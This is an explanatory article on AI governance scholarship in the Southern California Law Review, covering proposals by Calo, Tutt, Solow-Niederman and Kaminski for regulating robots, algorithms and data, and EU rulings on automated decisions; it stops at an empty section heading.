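# Southern California Law Review articles on AI governance and administrative law

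## The journal and the proposals for an AI agency

The *Southern California Law Review*, founded in 1927 and run by law students, is the main law journal of the University of Southern California's Gould School of Law. In 2019 and 2020 it published several articles on how law should govern artificial intelligence. The best known are Margot Kaminski's "Binary Governance", on decisions that algorithms make about individuals, such as whom to hire or lend to, and Alicia Solow-Niederman's "Administering Artificial Intelligence", on whether administrative law can cope with AI. Solow-Niederman was responding to earlier proposals for a new federal agency, including Ryan Calo's for robots in 2014 and Andrew Tutt's for algorithms in 2017.

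### How a law review works

Students choose and edit the contents of American law reviews, which is unusual among scholarly journals. According to the Southern California Law Review's *About Us* page, the dean of the law school delegates all decisions to a student editor-in-chief. The journal publishes one volume a year, in six issues. An issue normally contains several long articles by outside contributors, mostly law professors, and several "notes" by Gould students.

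The journal receives thousands of manuscripts a year, according to its *Submissions* page, and the editors pick about twelve articles, preferably under 35,000 words with footnotes. Craig (2007), in *Law review unveils online publication*, reported about 2,000 submissions for the same twelve places, an acceptance rate of 0.6%. This rate makes publication look harder than it is, because American legal scholars commonly send one manuscript to many law reviews at once. Craig was reporting the launch of Postscript, an online series for short responses and comments on new developments in the law. Postscript pieces now run to less than 2,000 words. The journal itself has appeared only online since Volume 99 (2025–2026).

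Capable law students choose the journal's articles and check their footnotes, but publication does not mean that machine learning specialists have vetted the technical claims.

It also does not give the argument any legal force. Judges must follow constitutions, statutes and the rulings of higher courts, but they may adopt or ignore scholarship, which lawyers call persuasive authority. Judges occasionally do adopt it, and this journal's most famous example is a case involving a ski resort.

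### Stone's trees

Christopher Stone taught property law at USC. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the book that grew out of his article, Stone (2010) recalled trying to win back a restless class by asking what the law would look like if rivers and trees had rights. The students were in uproar, and he set out to show that the idea was at least coherent. He decided that a river would have rights if a guardian could sue in its name, if the court measured the damage to the river rather than to people's income, and if the money went to restoring the river. He then asked the library for a live case in which this would change the result, and the librarians found one in half an hour.

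The US Forest Service had approved a $35 million Disney resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued to stop it. A plaintiff in federal court needs "standing", meaning an injury of its own, but the club had deliberately alleged harm only to the valley. The Supreme Court ruled against the club 4–3 in *Sierra Club v. Morton* in April 1972. Under Stone's theory, the valley could have been the plaintiff and the club its guardian.

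*Should Trees Have Standing?* (Stone, 1972) made that argument in a special issue on law and technology, where it plainly did not belong. Stone and the student editor had put it there because Justice William O. Douglas was writing the issue's preface and would see the drafts. The plan worked even faster than they had expected. McKeown's *The Trees Are Still Standing* reconstructs the sequence from court papers and interviews. Douglas drafted his dissent in about two hours after the oral argument in November 1971, and the draft already followed a summary of Stone's article. One of Douglas's law clerks, a protégé of Stone's, had probably given him the summary. Apparently nobody asked whether it was proper to send a justice a targeted argument while the case was pending.

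The best example of the journal's influence depended a good deal on personal acquaintance and resulted in a dissent, which is not binding law. Stone called the article's standing in environmental law "quite out of proportion to its actual impact on the courts".

Stone's article now comes up in debates about legal personhood for AI. Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights, in a paper that Quartz (2026) calls foundational. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay critical of AI personhood, traces Solum's framing to Stone and points out that Stone had mentioned computers as possible rights holders decades before other scholars. The essay also argues that later writers have changed the argument. Stone saw legal rights as something a society grants to advance its own values, so a river could receive them without thinking or intending anything. Several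 recent arguments for AI personhood start instead from how the machine behaves, or how people treat it, and conclude that the law must follow, so citing Stone does little to support them.

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, examines a 2022 Idaho statute and a 2024 Utah statute that rule out legal personhood for nature, animals and artificial intelligence but not for corporations.

### How a federal agency gets and uses power

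Mineral King was also an ordinary administrative law case. Administrative law covers what government agencies may do, how they make rules and decisions, and how courts review them. In Mineral King, an agency had given permission, someone objected, and judges had to decide whether they could review the agency's decision.

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, usually rulemaking, enforcement and adjudication. In rulemaking, the agency typically publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final rule that has the force of law. Enforcement means investigating and bringing cases against those who break the rules. Adjudication means deciding individual cases, often before the agency's own administrative law judges. Some agencies also have a stronger power, pre-market approval, under which a company may not sell a product until the agency has found it safe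 and effective.

Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* recounts at length how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acquired that power in stages. The Food and Drug Act of 1906 set only minimum standards of purity and labeling. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and sold it without testing for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children. Congress responded in 1938 with a statute that let the FDA review new drugs before sale. But the statute left companies much discretion over testing, and in 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide based on very poor trials. The FDA delayed the application for a year, during which doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress then required strictly controlled trials.

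A person injured by an agency's action can ask a court to set it aside, and the judge checks whether the agency kept within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. The trial court in the Mineral King case said its only function was to ensure that administrative action "conforms to the letter and intent of the law". Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, rather than deferring to the agency's reading as they often did before. Anyone designing an AI agency therefore needs Congress to define its powers carefully.

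### Calo's robotics commission

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo (2014) proposed a much more limited body than an agency like the FDA. Calo, then an assistant professor at the University of Washington, wrote the paper for the Brookings Institution and called it a thought experiment with a tentative conclusion.

Calo's opening example is Toyota. Drivers had reported that their cars accelerated on their own, and some experts suspected the software. The federal road safety agency did not have the expertise to check, so it borrowed engineers from NASA, who cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought this arrangement would not work in the long term. He also gave other examples of officials who lacked the expertise they needed. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011 with a definition so broad that it would have covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance,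 and had to repeal it and start again. The Federal Aviation Administration at first treated drones as a matter of safety alone and took up privacy only under heavy outside pressure.

Calo believed these problems belonged together for three reasons. Robots can do physical harm, which most software cannot. They show "emergent" behavior, meaning useful behavior that their operators could not have predicted in detail. And people respond to them socially, almost as they would to a person. Emergence is the hardest of the three for existing law to handle, because criminal statutes often require intent and civil liability often turns on what a person could have foreseen. Calo gives the example of an artist's program that bought random items on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where the artist lived, there would be nobody to prosecute under many statutes.

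The commission he imagined would be small: a handful of engineers and computer scientists working beside experts in law and policy. It would

- fund basic research in robotics and bring skilled technologists into government;
- advise other agencies, for instance on driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and high-speed trading;
- advise federal, state and local lawmakers;
- bring together industry, government, academics and nonprofit groups;
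- file briefs in court cases that turn on complicated hardware and software.

The agency Calo proposed would not make rules about the use of robots, at least not at first. He thought a general enforcement regime would be highly undesirable at such an early stage.

Calo conceded that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office could hold the expertise without a new body. But he argued that scattering it would make less and less sense as robotics grew, and that the country would want "the kernel of an agency" that might one day regulate in earnest. His argument is reasonable, but it rests on a forecast, and the Toyota episode supports it only in part, since borrowing NASA's expertise worked.

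The novelist Cory Doctorow had raised a different difficulty. He could not think of a legal principle that would apply to robots but not to computers. Calo replied that the law already treats physical harm differently. If a word processor destroys a document, the owner generally cannot sue the maker, but the doctrine that blocks the suit does not cover bodily injury. The reply is sound but limited, and it fits badly with Calo's own inclusion of trading programs, which have no body.

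### Tutt's FDA for algorithms

Tutt acknowledged a debt to Calo but differed from him on what to regulate and what powers an agency should have. Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, published his article in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017. He wanted the law to regulate algorithms, whatever machine they run in, and he wanted an agency with the power to reject them.

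Tutt was concerned with machine learning, in which programmers train a system on data until it finds a solution to a problem, rather than writing out the solution themselves. Such systems can be hard to predict and explain, even for the people who built them. Tutt compared them to drugs, which may work well even though nobody fully understands how, and whose side effects may appear only in use.

The agency would have three main powers. It could sort algorithms into classes by design, complexity and potential for harm, so that most would face no scrutiny. It could keep the dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. And it could require disclosure and restrict use, for example by approving a self-driving system for highways only. Tutt's illustrative scale runs from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to Type 4, a system that can improve itself recursively.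 He labeled Type 3 "Sentient" and defined it by the Turing test. The label is loose, since the test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, not whether it feels anything.

Much of the article explains why Tutt would not leave the matter to the courts. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, works after the harm and depends on finding someone at fault. Tutt saw three obstacles:

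- **Measuring responsibility.** Lawyers have a workable idea of what a careless driver is. They have none of a careless algorithm, and a strange decision may be a defect or the very thing that makes the system useful.
- **Tracing the harm.** If a hiring program turns away too many women, the cause may be a programming error, biased training data or chance.
- **Assigning blame to people.** One company may write the code, another sell the training data, and a third adapt the result to a use that neither foresaw.

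He added that some errors will be rare but serious, so lawsuits and damaged reputations would correct them too slowly. He admitted that tort law had handled the automobile, though imperfectly. The article gives far less space to criminal law, where Calo's point about intent is the better argument.

Tutt also rejected leaving regulation to the states, which he expected to set inconsistent standards, or to existing federal agencies, which might treat the same algorithm differently in a car and in a drone. He acknowledged the standard complaints about federal agencies, including tunnel vision and capture by the industries they oversee, but thought incoherence and inaction were the more likely dangers. He answered the objection that it was too soon to act by arguing that it could become too late almost immediately.

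Tutt's argument relies heavily on the history of the FDA. That history shows that Congress tends to grant such powers after people have died, and Tutt urged it to act sooner. It is weaker evidence that drug-style approval would suit software. One of his sample standards would require a self-driving system to show, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the usual calculation for rare events, the system would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident before it could be sold. Requiring a product to be "safe and effective for its intended use" also assumes that it has an intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot, unlike a car, hardly does.

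Solow-Niederman names both proposals in her abstract and finds them of "limited utility" for lasting governance.

### The journal's AI articles, 2019–2020

The Southern California Law Review gives these dates for its main pieces on AI and algorithms from the period:

- June 2019: Joseph Avery, "An Uneasy Dance with Data", Postscript, Volume 93.
- September 2019: Margot Kaminski, "Binary Governance", Volume 92, No. 6.
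- September 2019: Christopher Odinet, "The New Data of Student Debt", Volume 92, No. 6.
- November 2019: Frank Fagan and Saul Levmore, "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion", Volume 93, No. 1.
- September 2020: Alicia Solow-Niederman, "Administering Artificial Intelligence", Volume 93, No. 4, although its formal citation carries the year 2019.

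## Solow-Niederman's case for governing data

Alicia Solow-Niederman rejected both the robotics commission and the FDA for algorithms, but she still wanted the government involved. She feared that large companies would make rules for everyone else through the software they write, and she doubted that a new agency could prevent it. She proposed instead to govern the data from which companies build AI.

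The abstract of Solow-Niederman's *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the steps of her argument, which is based on the law as of early March 2020. She discussed the article that April in a podcast interview, the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *Holding Algorithms Accountable* (2020). The examples and her reasoning about drugs and the environment come from the interview.

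### Why agencies struggle with AI

Solow-Niederman granted that administrative law was a natural place to look for help, since agencies already regulate other highly technical subjects, such as drugs and pollution. But she called AI "unique, even if it is not different in kind". In her view, its speed, complexity and unpredictability strain agencies' usual methods.

Speed is the simplest problem. An agency can spend years on a single rule, and a company can build and replace several systems in that time. Even a fast regulator would have trouble predicting what a system will do. In the interview, Solow-Niederman imagined programmers telling a cleaning robot to clean up everything as quickly as possible, and the robot knocking over whatever is in its path. She compared it to Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in American children's books who takes every instruction literally. If the programmers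 did not foresee this, a regulator probably could not have written a rule against it.

A transport regulator can still deal with AI in cars, and a bank regulator with AI in lending. In the abstract, Solow-Niederman says only that this sector-by-sector approach reaches its limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019), which she co-wrote, helps to explain why. AI has no clear boundary, so legislators find it hard to define what a regulator would have power over. It also fits existing sectors partly by accident, because companies are selling it to people who already make the relevant decisions, such as doctors, drivers and stockbrokers. Parson and colleagues thought AI might later do things that no single person or company does today, such as coordinating economic activity on a larger scale than any present firm. It is hard to say which sector's regulator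 would oversee that.

Solow-Niederman adds in the abstract that private companies have far more money and expertise than the government. She told her interviewer that a national AI commission had requested $2 billion in federal funding for 2021, which she called "just a pittance" next to private spending. She acknowledged that money was not everything and that the government also did classified research. Calo had also worried about expertise and proposed hiring engineers, but Solow-Niederman thought that would leave a deeper problem. She wrote in the abstract of *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft for a conference on robots and law that year, that this problem would remain even if the government could correct the imbalance.

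### Coding choices as policy

The deeper problem is that programmers make choices that look technical but work like rules. Solow-Niederman's main example is software that estimates whether a person charged with a crime will commit another one. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so developers use a substitute, usually whether similar people were rearrested in the past. But police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, and residents there are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. Developers must also decide whether to count an arrest that never led to a charge, or an arrest for something that is no longer a crime. A legislature could debate these questions, but often whoever prepares the data set settles them.

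Fairness raises the same difficulty. Solow-Niederman said there were more than 21 statistical ways to measure it. If a state chooses one measure and applies it everywhere, the error rates for particular groups can still differ from county to county, because the counties have different populations. The officials who chose the measure may never have considered this.

She concluded that AI was heading toward "private governance", in which firms' choices set the rules that others live under. The criminal justice example supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that technical work can conceal policy, whoever commissions it. But state laws required many of the risk tools she had in mind, and California's statewide version was on hold pending a referendum, so voters there had more say over it than they have over most software.

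A better example of private governance is a crash that Solow-Niederman discussed for another purpose. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognize her, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking to give a smoother ride, according to Solow-Niederman's account of the preliminary crash investigation. The company thereby weighed comfort against safety for everyone who used that road.

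### Drug approval and constant updates

Drug approval appealed to Solow-Niederman as a model because the FDA also has to balance innovation against danger, and does so fairly well. But she rejected it as a general solution for algorithms. Drugs take years and a great deal of money to develop, so a long review adds proportionately less delay than it would for algorithms, which can be much quicker to build. A drug's composition also stays the same after approval, whereas companies change their software all the time and could not practically seek approval for every adjustment. She added that they should change it, because a system trained on old data makes worse predictions as conditions change. She called the conflict between approval and updating "irreconcilable".

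The point about delay is weaker against Tutt than it sounds, because he wanted approval only for certain classes of algorithm, and Solow-Niederman was objecting to approval "across the board". She even said that medical AI should face the same rigorous testing as any other medical innovation. Her point about updates is stronger because it applies to every algorithm that needs approval, even if few do.

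The FDA has since found a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. Under a "predetermined change control plan", it can ask for permission in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the FDA reviews the planned changes as part of the first marketing application. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, the plan should describe

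- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- how it will develop, test and introduce them;
- what effects they are likely to have.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and wants to retrain it every few months on images from new scanners. Its plan would specify where the new images will come from, which separate scans it will use for testing, and how many strokes the software must catch before release. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without a new application. If the company wants the software to diagnose tumors too, it has to go back to the FDA. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance covers all three main routes to market for devices and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations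 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

This shows that "irreconcilable" was too strong. A regulator can approve a method of updating instead of each update, and the method can include new data. But the manufacturer has to know in advance what it will change and how to tell whether the change worked. That is realistic for a stroke detector but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, where a new version may gain abilities that its developer did not plan and has no test for. The arrangement also doesn't speed up the first approval. And the manufacturer, which knows the product best, writes the plan, so an agency short of experts would struggle to notice that a proposed test was too easy.

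Requiring approval gives an agency leverage over companies, an advantage that the comparison with drug development does not bring out. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug companies have a strong motive to obey the FDA because they cannot sell without its permission. Large technology companies, by contrast, can treat fines as a routine expense. If private power is the main worry, as it was for Solow-Niederman, this is a serious reason to want an agency that can withhold approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) accordingly recommends seriously considering approval for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but says that much groundwork must come first.

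### Critics who find an agency too restrictive

In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also used the argument about updates but reached a very different conclusion. It objected that companies update AI weekly or even daily, so official assessments would often be obsolete before they were finished. It predicted that developers would move to other countries if the process became too burdensome.

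R Street mainly argued that an agency makes sense when a problem needs special knowledge that other agencies lack. AI has a common technical core, but judging a policing tool takes different policy knowledge from judging a music app, and existing agencies already have most of that knowledge. An agency for all uses of AI would therefore regulate the entire economy and become a "shadow legislator". R Street also feared capture, since the leading AI companies would help write the first rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. It noted how friendly senators had been to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a hearing in May 2023 where he and other witnesses called for regulation.

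Solow-Niederman and R Street both doubted the value of a new agency, but for different reasons. R Street thought it would have too much power over companies, while Solow-Niederman saw "limited utility" in it because it would do too little to keep the public in charge of them. R Street preferred existing agencies, market pressure and private codes of conduct. Solow-Niederman considered neither existing agencies nor private codes adequate. Opponents of AI regulation can use her point about updates, but her conclusion doesn't support their position. She ended her interview by asking listeners not to treat regulation as the enemy of innovation.

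R Street is more convincing about policy expertise, but Solow-Niederman makes the stronger case where an AI system spans several sectors or where no one's job includes addressing the harm.

### Environmental law and voluntary standards

Solow-Niederman considered environmental law the most promising comparison. Ecosystem managers must deal with water, wildlife and human activity at once, and act before the science is complete. Private companies also play a leading role, as they do in AI.

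Environmental regulators have sometimes used "collaborative governance", which means negotiating and sharing work with companies instead of just giving them orders. Kaminski makes this approach one half of her proposal. Solow-Niederman was more wary, because experience had shown a great risk that companies would escape responsibility for their actions and the partnership would not be real. She argued that success depends on the starting conditions, and that in American AI the government was too weak to be an equal partner. She did not rule out collaboration later, but she wanted more public investment first, partly because she did not want the government to handle everything.

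Her warning is plausible, although in the interview she names no environmental program that failed this way. Environmental law also relies heavily on permits and binding pollution limits, and a company has more reason to negotiate honestly when the alternative is a strict order. That suggests giving an AI regulator some hard powers before asking it to collaborate, which supports part of Tutt's case.

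She had similar doubts about soft law, meaning voluntary standards and codes of conduct. "We're drowning in soft law," she said. Data scientists, programmers, hardware specialists, lawyers and executives all work on an AI product, and it is unclear whose code would apply or why the others would follow it. She thought voluntary standards could work better for technical specifications than for fairness or privacy, where people disagree about the goal. She concluded that soft law could be necessary but was not sufficient, though she hoped the government might bring developers together to build a professional ethic.

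She later became more skeptical even of technical standards. In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, she argued that the people who write AI standards make value judgments under political and commercial pressure. Admitting this may make the standards less useful, because their appeal depends on offering one best formula that everyone can adopt. Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend voluntary standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They accept that ideal governance is out of reach, but argue that voluntary standards developed in an open process with many participants are the most promising "second-best". They cite the success of such standards with earlier digital technologies.

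That record is relevant, but many of those standards helped products work together, which companies already wanted. A company has less to gain from a standard that requires it to forgo valuable data.

Soft law may spread in any case. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that industry self-regulation will become a primary form of American AI governance in the near term, because federal policy changes with each president and the states are passing inconsistent laws. Some of this self-regulation could be strict, with audits and penalties for members who break the rules, although antitrust law limits how far competitors may police one another. If the prediction is right, the private governance Solow-Niederman discusses will develop partly for lack of consistent public rules.

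### Why data, and what it misses

Clearview AI best illustrates Solow-Niederman's case for governing data. The company copied huge numbers of photographs from public websites and used them to build a tool that identifies people by their faces. Solow-Niederman said other companies could have done this for some time, and that only a shared sense that it was a bad idea had held them back. People who posted pictures on social media had not agreed to this use, and the product was already on sale before the public could discuss it.

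A rule about collecting the photographs would have applied earlier, making the company justify itself before building anything and giving the public a chance to decide which values to protect. Solow-Niederman preferred this to regulating finished systems with "a hammer". She admitted that she did not know the right overall solution. Her abstract proposes governing data in addition to dealing with what algorithms produce.

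Later events gave her some support. An Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting scans of a person's face. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under it, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. So a data rule in one state had national effects. But the settlement came years after Clearview had collected the photographs, and police outside Illinois could remain customers.

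Data rules fit Solow-Niederman's other examples less well. A regulator could improve the crime predictions by forbidding the use of arrests that never led to charges, but that would not settle how high a score should count as dangerous or which definition of fairness to use. Uber's decision to disable the brakes had nothing to do with data. Her remedy therefore reaches only some of the technical choices that work like policies, although her diagnosis covers them all. The 2019 draft abstract contained nearly the whole diagnosis without mentioning data, which suggests that the diagnosis could support other remedies.

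Regulating an input works best when the input itself causes the harm. Lead in gasoline poisons people whichever engine burns it, so limiting the lead is enough. Data is different because the same collection of face images can train a tool that unlocks a phone or one that tracks protesters.

Whoever writes and enforces the data rules would also face the same shortage of money and expertise as any other agency. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Licensure as Data Governance* argues that regulators usually presume a company's use of data is legal and investigate only when they become suspicious, but trade secrecy and technical complexity hide most of what might make them suspicious. It proposes requiring a license in advance. Aaronson's *How to Regulate AI?* similarly suggests that Congress consider licensing AI companies that scrape data and making them check its quality. These proposals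 bring advance permission back into data governance. They can avoid the problem of constant updates only if the government licenses the company rather than every new batch of data.

A more recent difficulty is that developers supplement data collected from people with synthetic data, which other AI models generate. A company could train one model on copyrighted books, have it write millions of new passages, and train a second model on those. The second model would benefit from the books without any of them appearing in its training data. A rule could still cover this practice, but the regulator would have to trace where the synthetic text came from.

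Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, poses a harder problem for data governance. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The practice tasks may contain nobody's photographs or writing, so there is no one to ask for consent. The scoring matters most. A developer that rewards an assistant for keeping users talking will get a different product from one that rewards it for solving their problem quickly, even if both start with the same data. The scoring rule is as clear an example of code acting as policy as any in the interview, and an ordinary data law would not cover it.

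This limit was foreseeable, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had already mastered chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Solow-Niederman said in the interview that she was concentrating on systems that find patterns in very large data sets, and her argument is sound for those systems. Leading models still begin with enormous amounts of human writing and images. Data rules therefore remain a good way to protect the people who made or appear in that material, but the rules are no longer enough to control how the finished system behaves.

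Solow-Niederman's later article, *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026), argues that privacy law and copyright law, the two main bodies of American law that govern data, are blurring into each other and that AI companies take advantage of this. OpenAI has argued that its training data was public, and therefore free of both privacy and copyright restrictions, while refusing to disclose the data because it was confidential. When newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted it to preserve records of what ChatGPT had produced, the company objected that this would violate its users' privacy.

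Companies can also get data legally in ways that leave individuals little choice. They buy it from other businesses without asking the people it concerns, or they obtain broad consent through terms of service. Both methods favor large, established companies, which can afford the purchases or already have the users. In 2020, Solow-Niederman saw governing data as a way for the public to regain some control over those companies. She now proposes managing the overlap between privacy and copyright by borrowing from conflict of laws, the rules judges use to decide which jurisdiction's law applies when more than one could govern a dispute.

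## Individual rights, shared oversight and human override

Data rules apply before a company builds its system. In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski was more concerned with what happens afterward, when the system turns someone down for a job or a loan. She wanted that person to have rights against the decision, and regulators and companies to oversee the whole system together. This summary takes the outline of her argument from the paper's abstract and the detail from extracts on a wiki about personal data.

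### Three concerns about a refused loan

Kaminski thought algorithms were hard to govern partly because people disagree about why to regulate them. Suppose a student applies online for a loan and the lender's software refuses her. Odinet's *The New Data of Student Debt*, which appeared in the same issue, explains in its abstract what such software may consider. Online lenders such as SoFi and Upstart use an applicant's major, test scores and college, and even the rate at which the college's former students default on their loans. Kaminski sorts the possible objections to the refusal into three groups:

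- **Instrumental** concerns are about bad results. The lender may have the wrong test score on file, or its software may refuse black applicants more often than equally reliable white ones.
- **Dignitary** concerns are about respect for the student as a person. The lender has judged her partly by what other people from her college did with their loans.
- **Justificatory** concerns are about whether the decision is legitimate. Even if default rates predict repayment well, the lender should have to defend using them, and the student should be able to raise something the software doesn't know, such as a job offer.

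Kaminski divides the dignitary concerns further. One view, mostly European, is that letting a machine decide about a human being is disrespectful in itself. Another is that people should not be judged by the categories they fall into. A third is that secret profiles can undermine autonomy by limiting the choices people see and making them easier to manipulate.

The first view is the hardest to defend. A bank clerk who follows a printed scoring table treats the student no more personally than software does, and the student might prefer the software to a prejudiced clerk. The justificatory concern identifies a clearer difference between people and machines. Kaminski gives the example of a driver speeding to the hospital. A police officer can see that the reason for speeding matters even if nobody wrote an exception for it.

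No single method deals with all three concerns. An auditor who compares ten thousand applications can find that the lender treats black applicants unfairly, and a regulator can make the lender fix its software. But the audit gives this student no chance to correct her file or argue her case. A hearing would give her that chance, but she cannot see the pattern from her one application.

Kaminski therefore proposed combining collaborative governance with individual "due process" rights, which in American law mean roughly notice of a decision and a fair chance to contest it. Under collaborative governance, regulators would draw on a company's knowledge, fit the requirements to its business and try to change how it makes decisions internally. Solow-Niederman doubted that the American government was strong enough to be an equal partner in this arrangement. Kaminski had a related worry and insisted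 that the collaboration would fail unless the public and the people affected could hold both regulators and companies to account.

She also warned that the two halves would sometimes conflict. For example, a lender might be more honest with a regulator about its software's flaws if rejected applicants could not later use the admission in court.

### Both halves in the GDPR

Kaminski's main example of a binary system is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, in force since May 2018. Article 22 lets a company fully automate a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.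 Article 15 also lets her ask for her data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The collaborative half gives companies much of the work of applying the law:

- Before starting high-risk processing, a company must write an impact assessment that describes its plans, the risks to people and its safeguards. If the remaining risk is high, it must consult the regulator.
- An industry association can draft a code of conduct for its members and submit it to the regulator for approval.
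- A company can ask an accredited body to certify that its processing meets the GDPR's requirements.

Kaminski found a serious flaw in this half. Companies should discuss impact assessments with both regulators and outsiders, such as the people affected or groups that represent them, but under the GDPR they mostly use assessments internally and sometimes discuss them with regulators. She thought that excluding outsiders threatened both the quality and the legitimacy of the rules.

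Kaminski concluded that individual rights would also have to help reveal how a lender treats people in general. If hundreds of rejected applicants asked for their data, a newspaper or campaign group could combine the answers, which might lead to public pressure or an official investigation. She admitted that this would be slow, expensive and difficult to coordinate.

In a later paper she emphasized impact assessments more. The abstract of Kaminski and Malgieri's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2019) calls the debate over a right to explanation "too narrow" and recommends using the assessment to produce explanations at several levels. For example, a lender could explain its whole scoring system to the public and a particular refusal to the student. This would partly fix the flaw if companies published the general explanation.

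### The objection that explanations are an illusion

Law professor Lilian Edwards and technology researcher Michael Veale had already argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that explanation rights would do little for most people. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", their term for a right to information that gives people no real remedy.

Some of their objections were about drafting. Edwards and Veale (2018) pointed out in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that very few significant decisions are "solely" automated, because a person is usually involved, if only nominally. The right to an explanation appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, and not in the binding text of Article 22. It was also unclear whether Article 15 entitled the student to an account of her own refusal or just a general description of the model, and a company could invoke trade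 secrets. A 2016 French law did better on some of these points. It covers software that only assists an official and can require the government to reveal how much weight each factor received, but it does not apply to private companies.

Better drafting would not solve the practical problems. Edwards and Veale observed that few ordinary people had ever used their existing right to request their data, and that mainly journalists and insiders used it well. Even a good explanation might not help the student, because bias often becomes visible only when many applicants are compared. They compared explanation to consent, which began as a real privacy protection but became a formality because almost nobody reads privacy policies. They still thought individual rights should have a role, but they wanted more effort to go into designing better systems and helping regulators and nonprofit groups examine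 them.

Kaminski's argument suggests two answers. First, the objection mostly concerns the instrumental value of explanations. An explanation that uncovers no bias can still treat the student with respect and let her dispute the lender's reasons. This is a good reply for people who use their rights, but it doesn't help the majority who never will. Second, organizations can combine individual requests. Edwards and Veale had considered this and thought it unlikely to work without much better legal and technical means of acting together.

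Individual rights have sometimes worked. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers, as the German news site netzpolitik.org notes in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ruled largely in favor of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, and found that the human role in those dismissals was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had lost their jobs, which gave them a good reason to fight, and they had the support of a union and a specialist nonprofit. Someone refused a small loan would probably try another lender instead of contesting the decision.

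Outsiders can also find bias without any applicant exercising individual rights. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, asked Upstart for quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard, a historically black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method but later agreed to let an outside law firm review its lending. The test supports Odinet's account, from the year before, of the risk of discrimination. It also supports Edwards and Veale, because a few well-designed comparisons revealed a price difference that no single applicant could have learned about from an explanation.

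Kaminski hoped that publicity would also influence markets, but a later article in the journal gives some reason for doubt. According to the abstract of Dammann's *On Electronic Word of Mouth and Consumer Protection* (2021), online reviews cannot replace legal protections, because merchants manipulate them and the companies that run review systems have little incentive to fix them. If customers struggle to judge ordinary products from one another's reviews, they will have even more trouble judging a scoring model.

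### What the EU's highest court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled several of the legal questions that Edwards and Veale raised. In the first case, a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. If the court had agreed, these rules would not have required SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated her score, and the bank could not have explained it.

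In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency can therefore no longer avoid the rule because a bank employee formally approves each refusal. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition with exceptions, so companies must obey it even if nobody complains. But it did not ban credit scores, and national judges still have to decide how much influence is "strong".

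In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could instead tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

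These rulings remove much of the doubt about whether a right to explanation exists, and they strengthen the individual-rights half of Kaminski's approach. The student could now learn that a different college would have changed her result. But she would still have to ask, and she would not learn from the answer whether the lender discriminates against people like her.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

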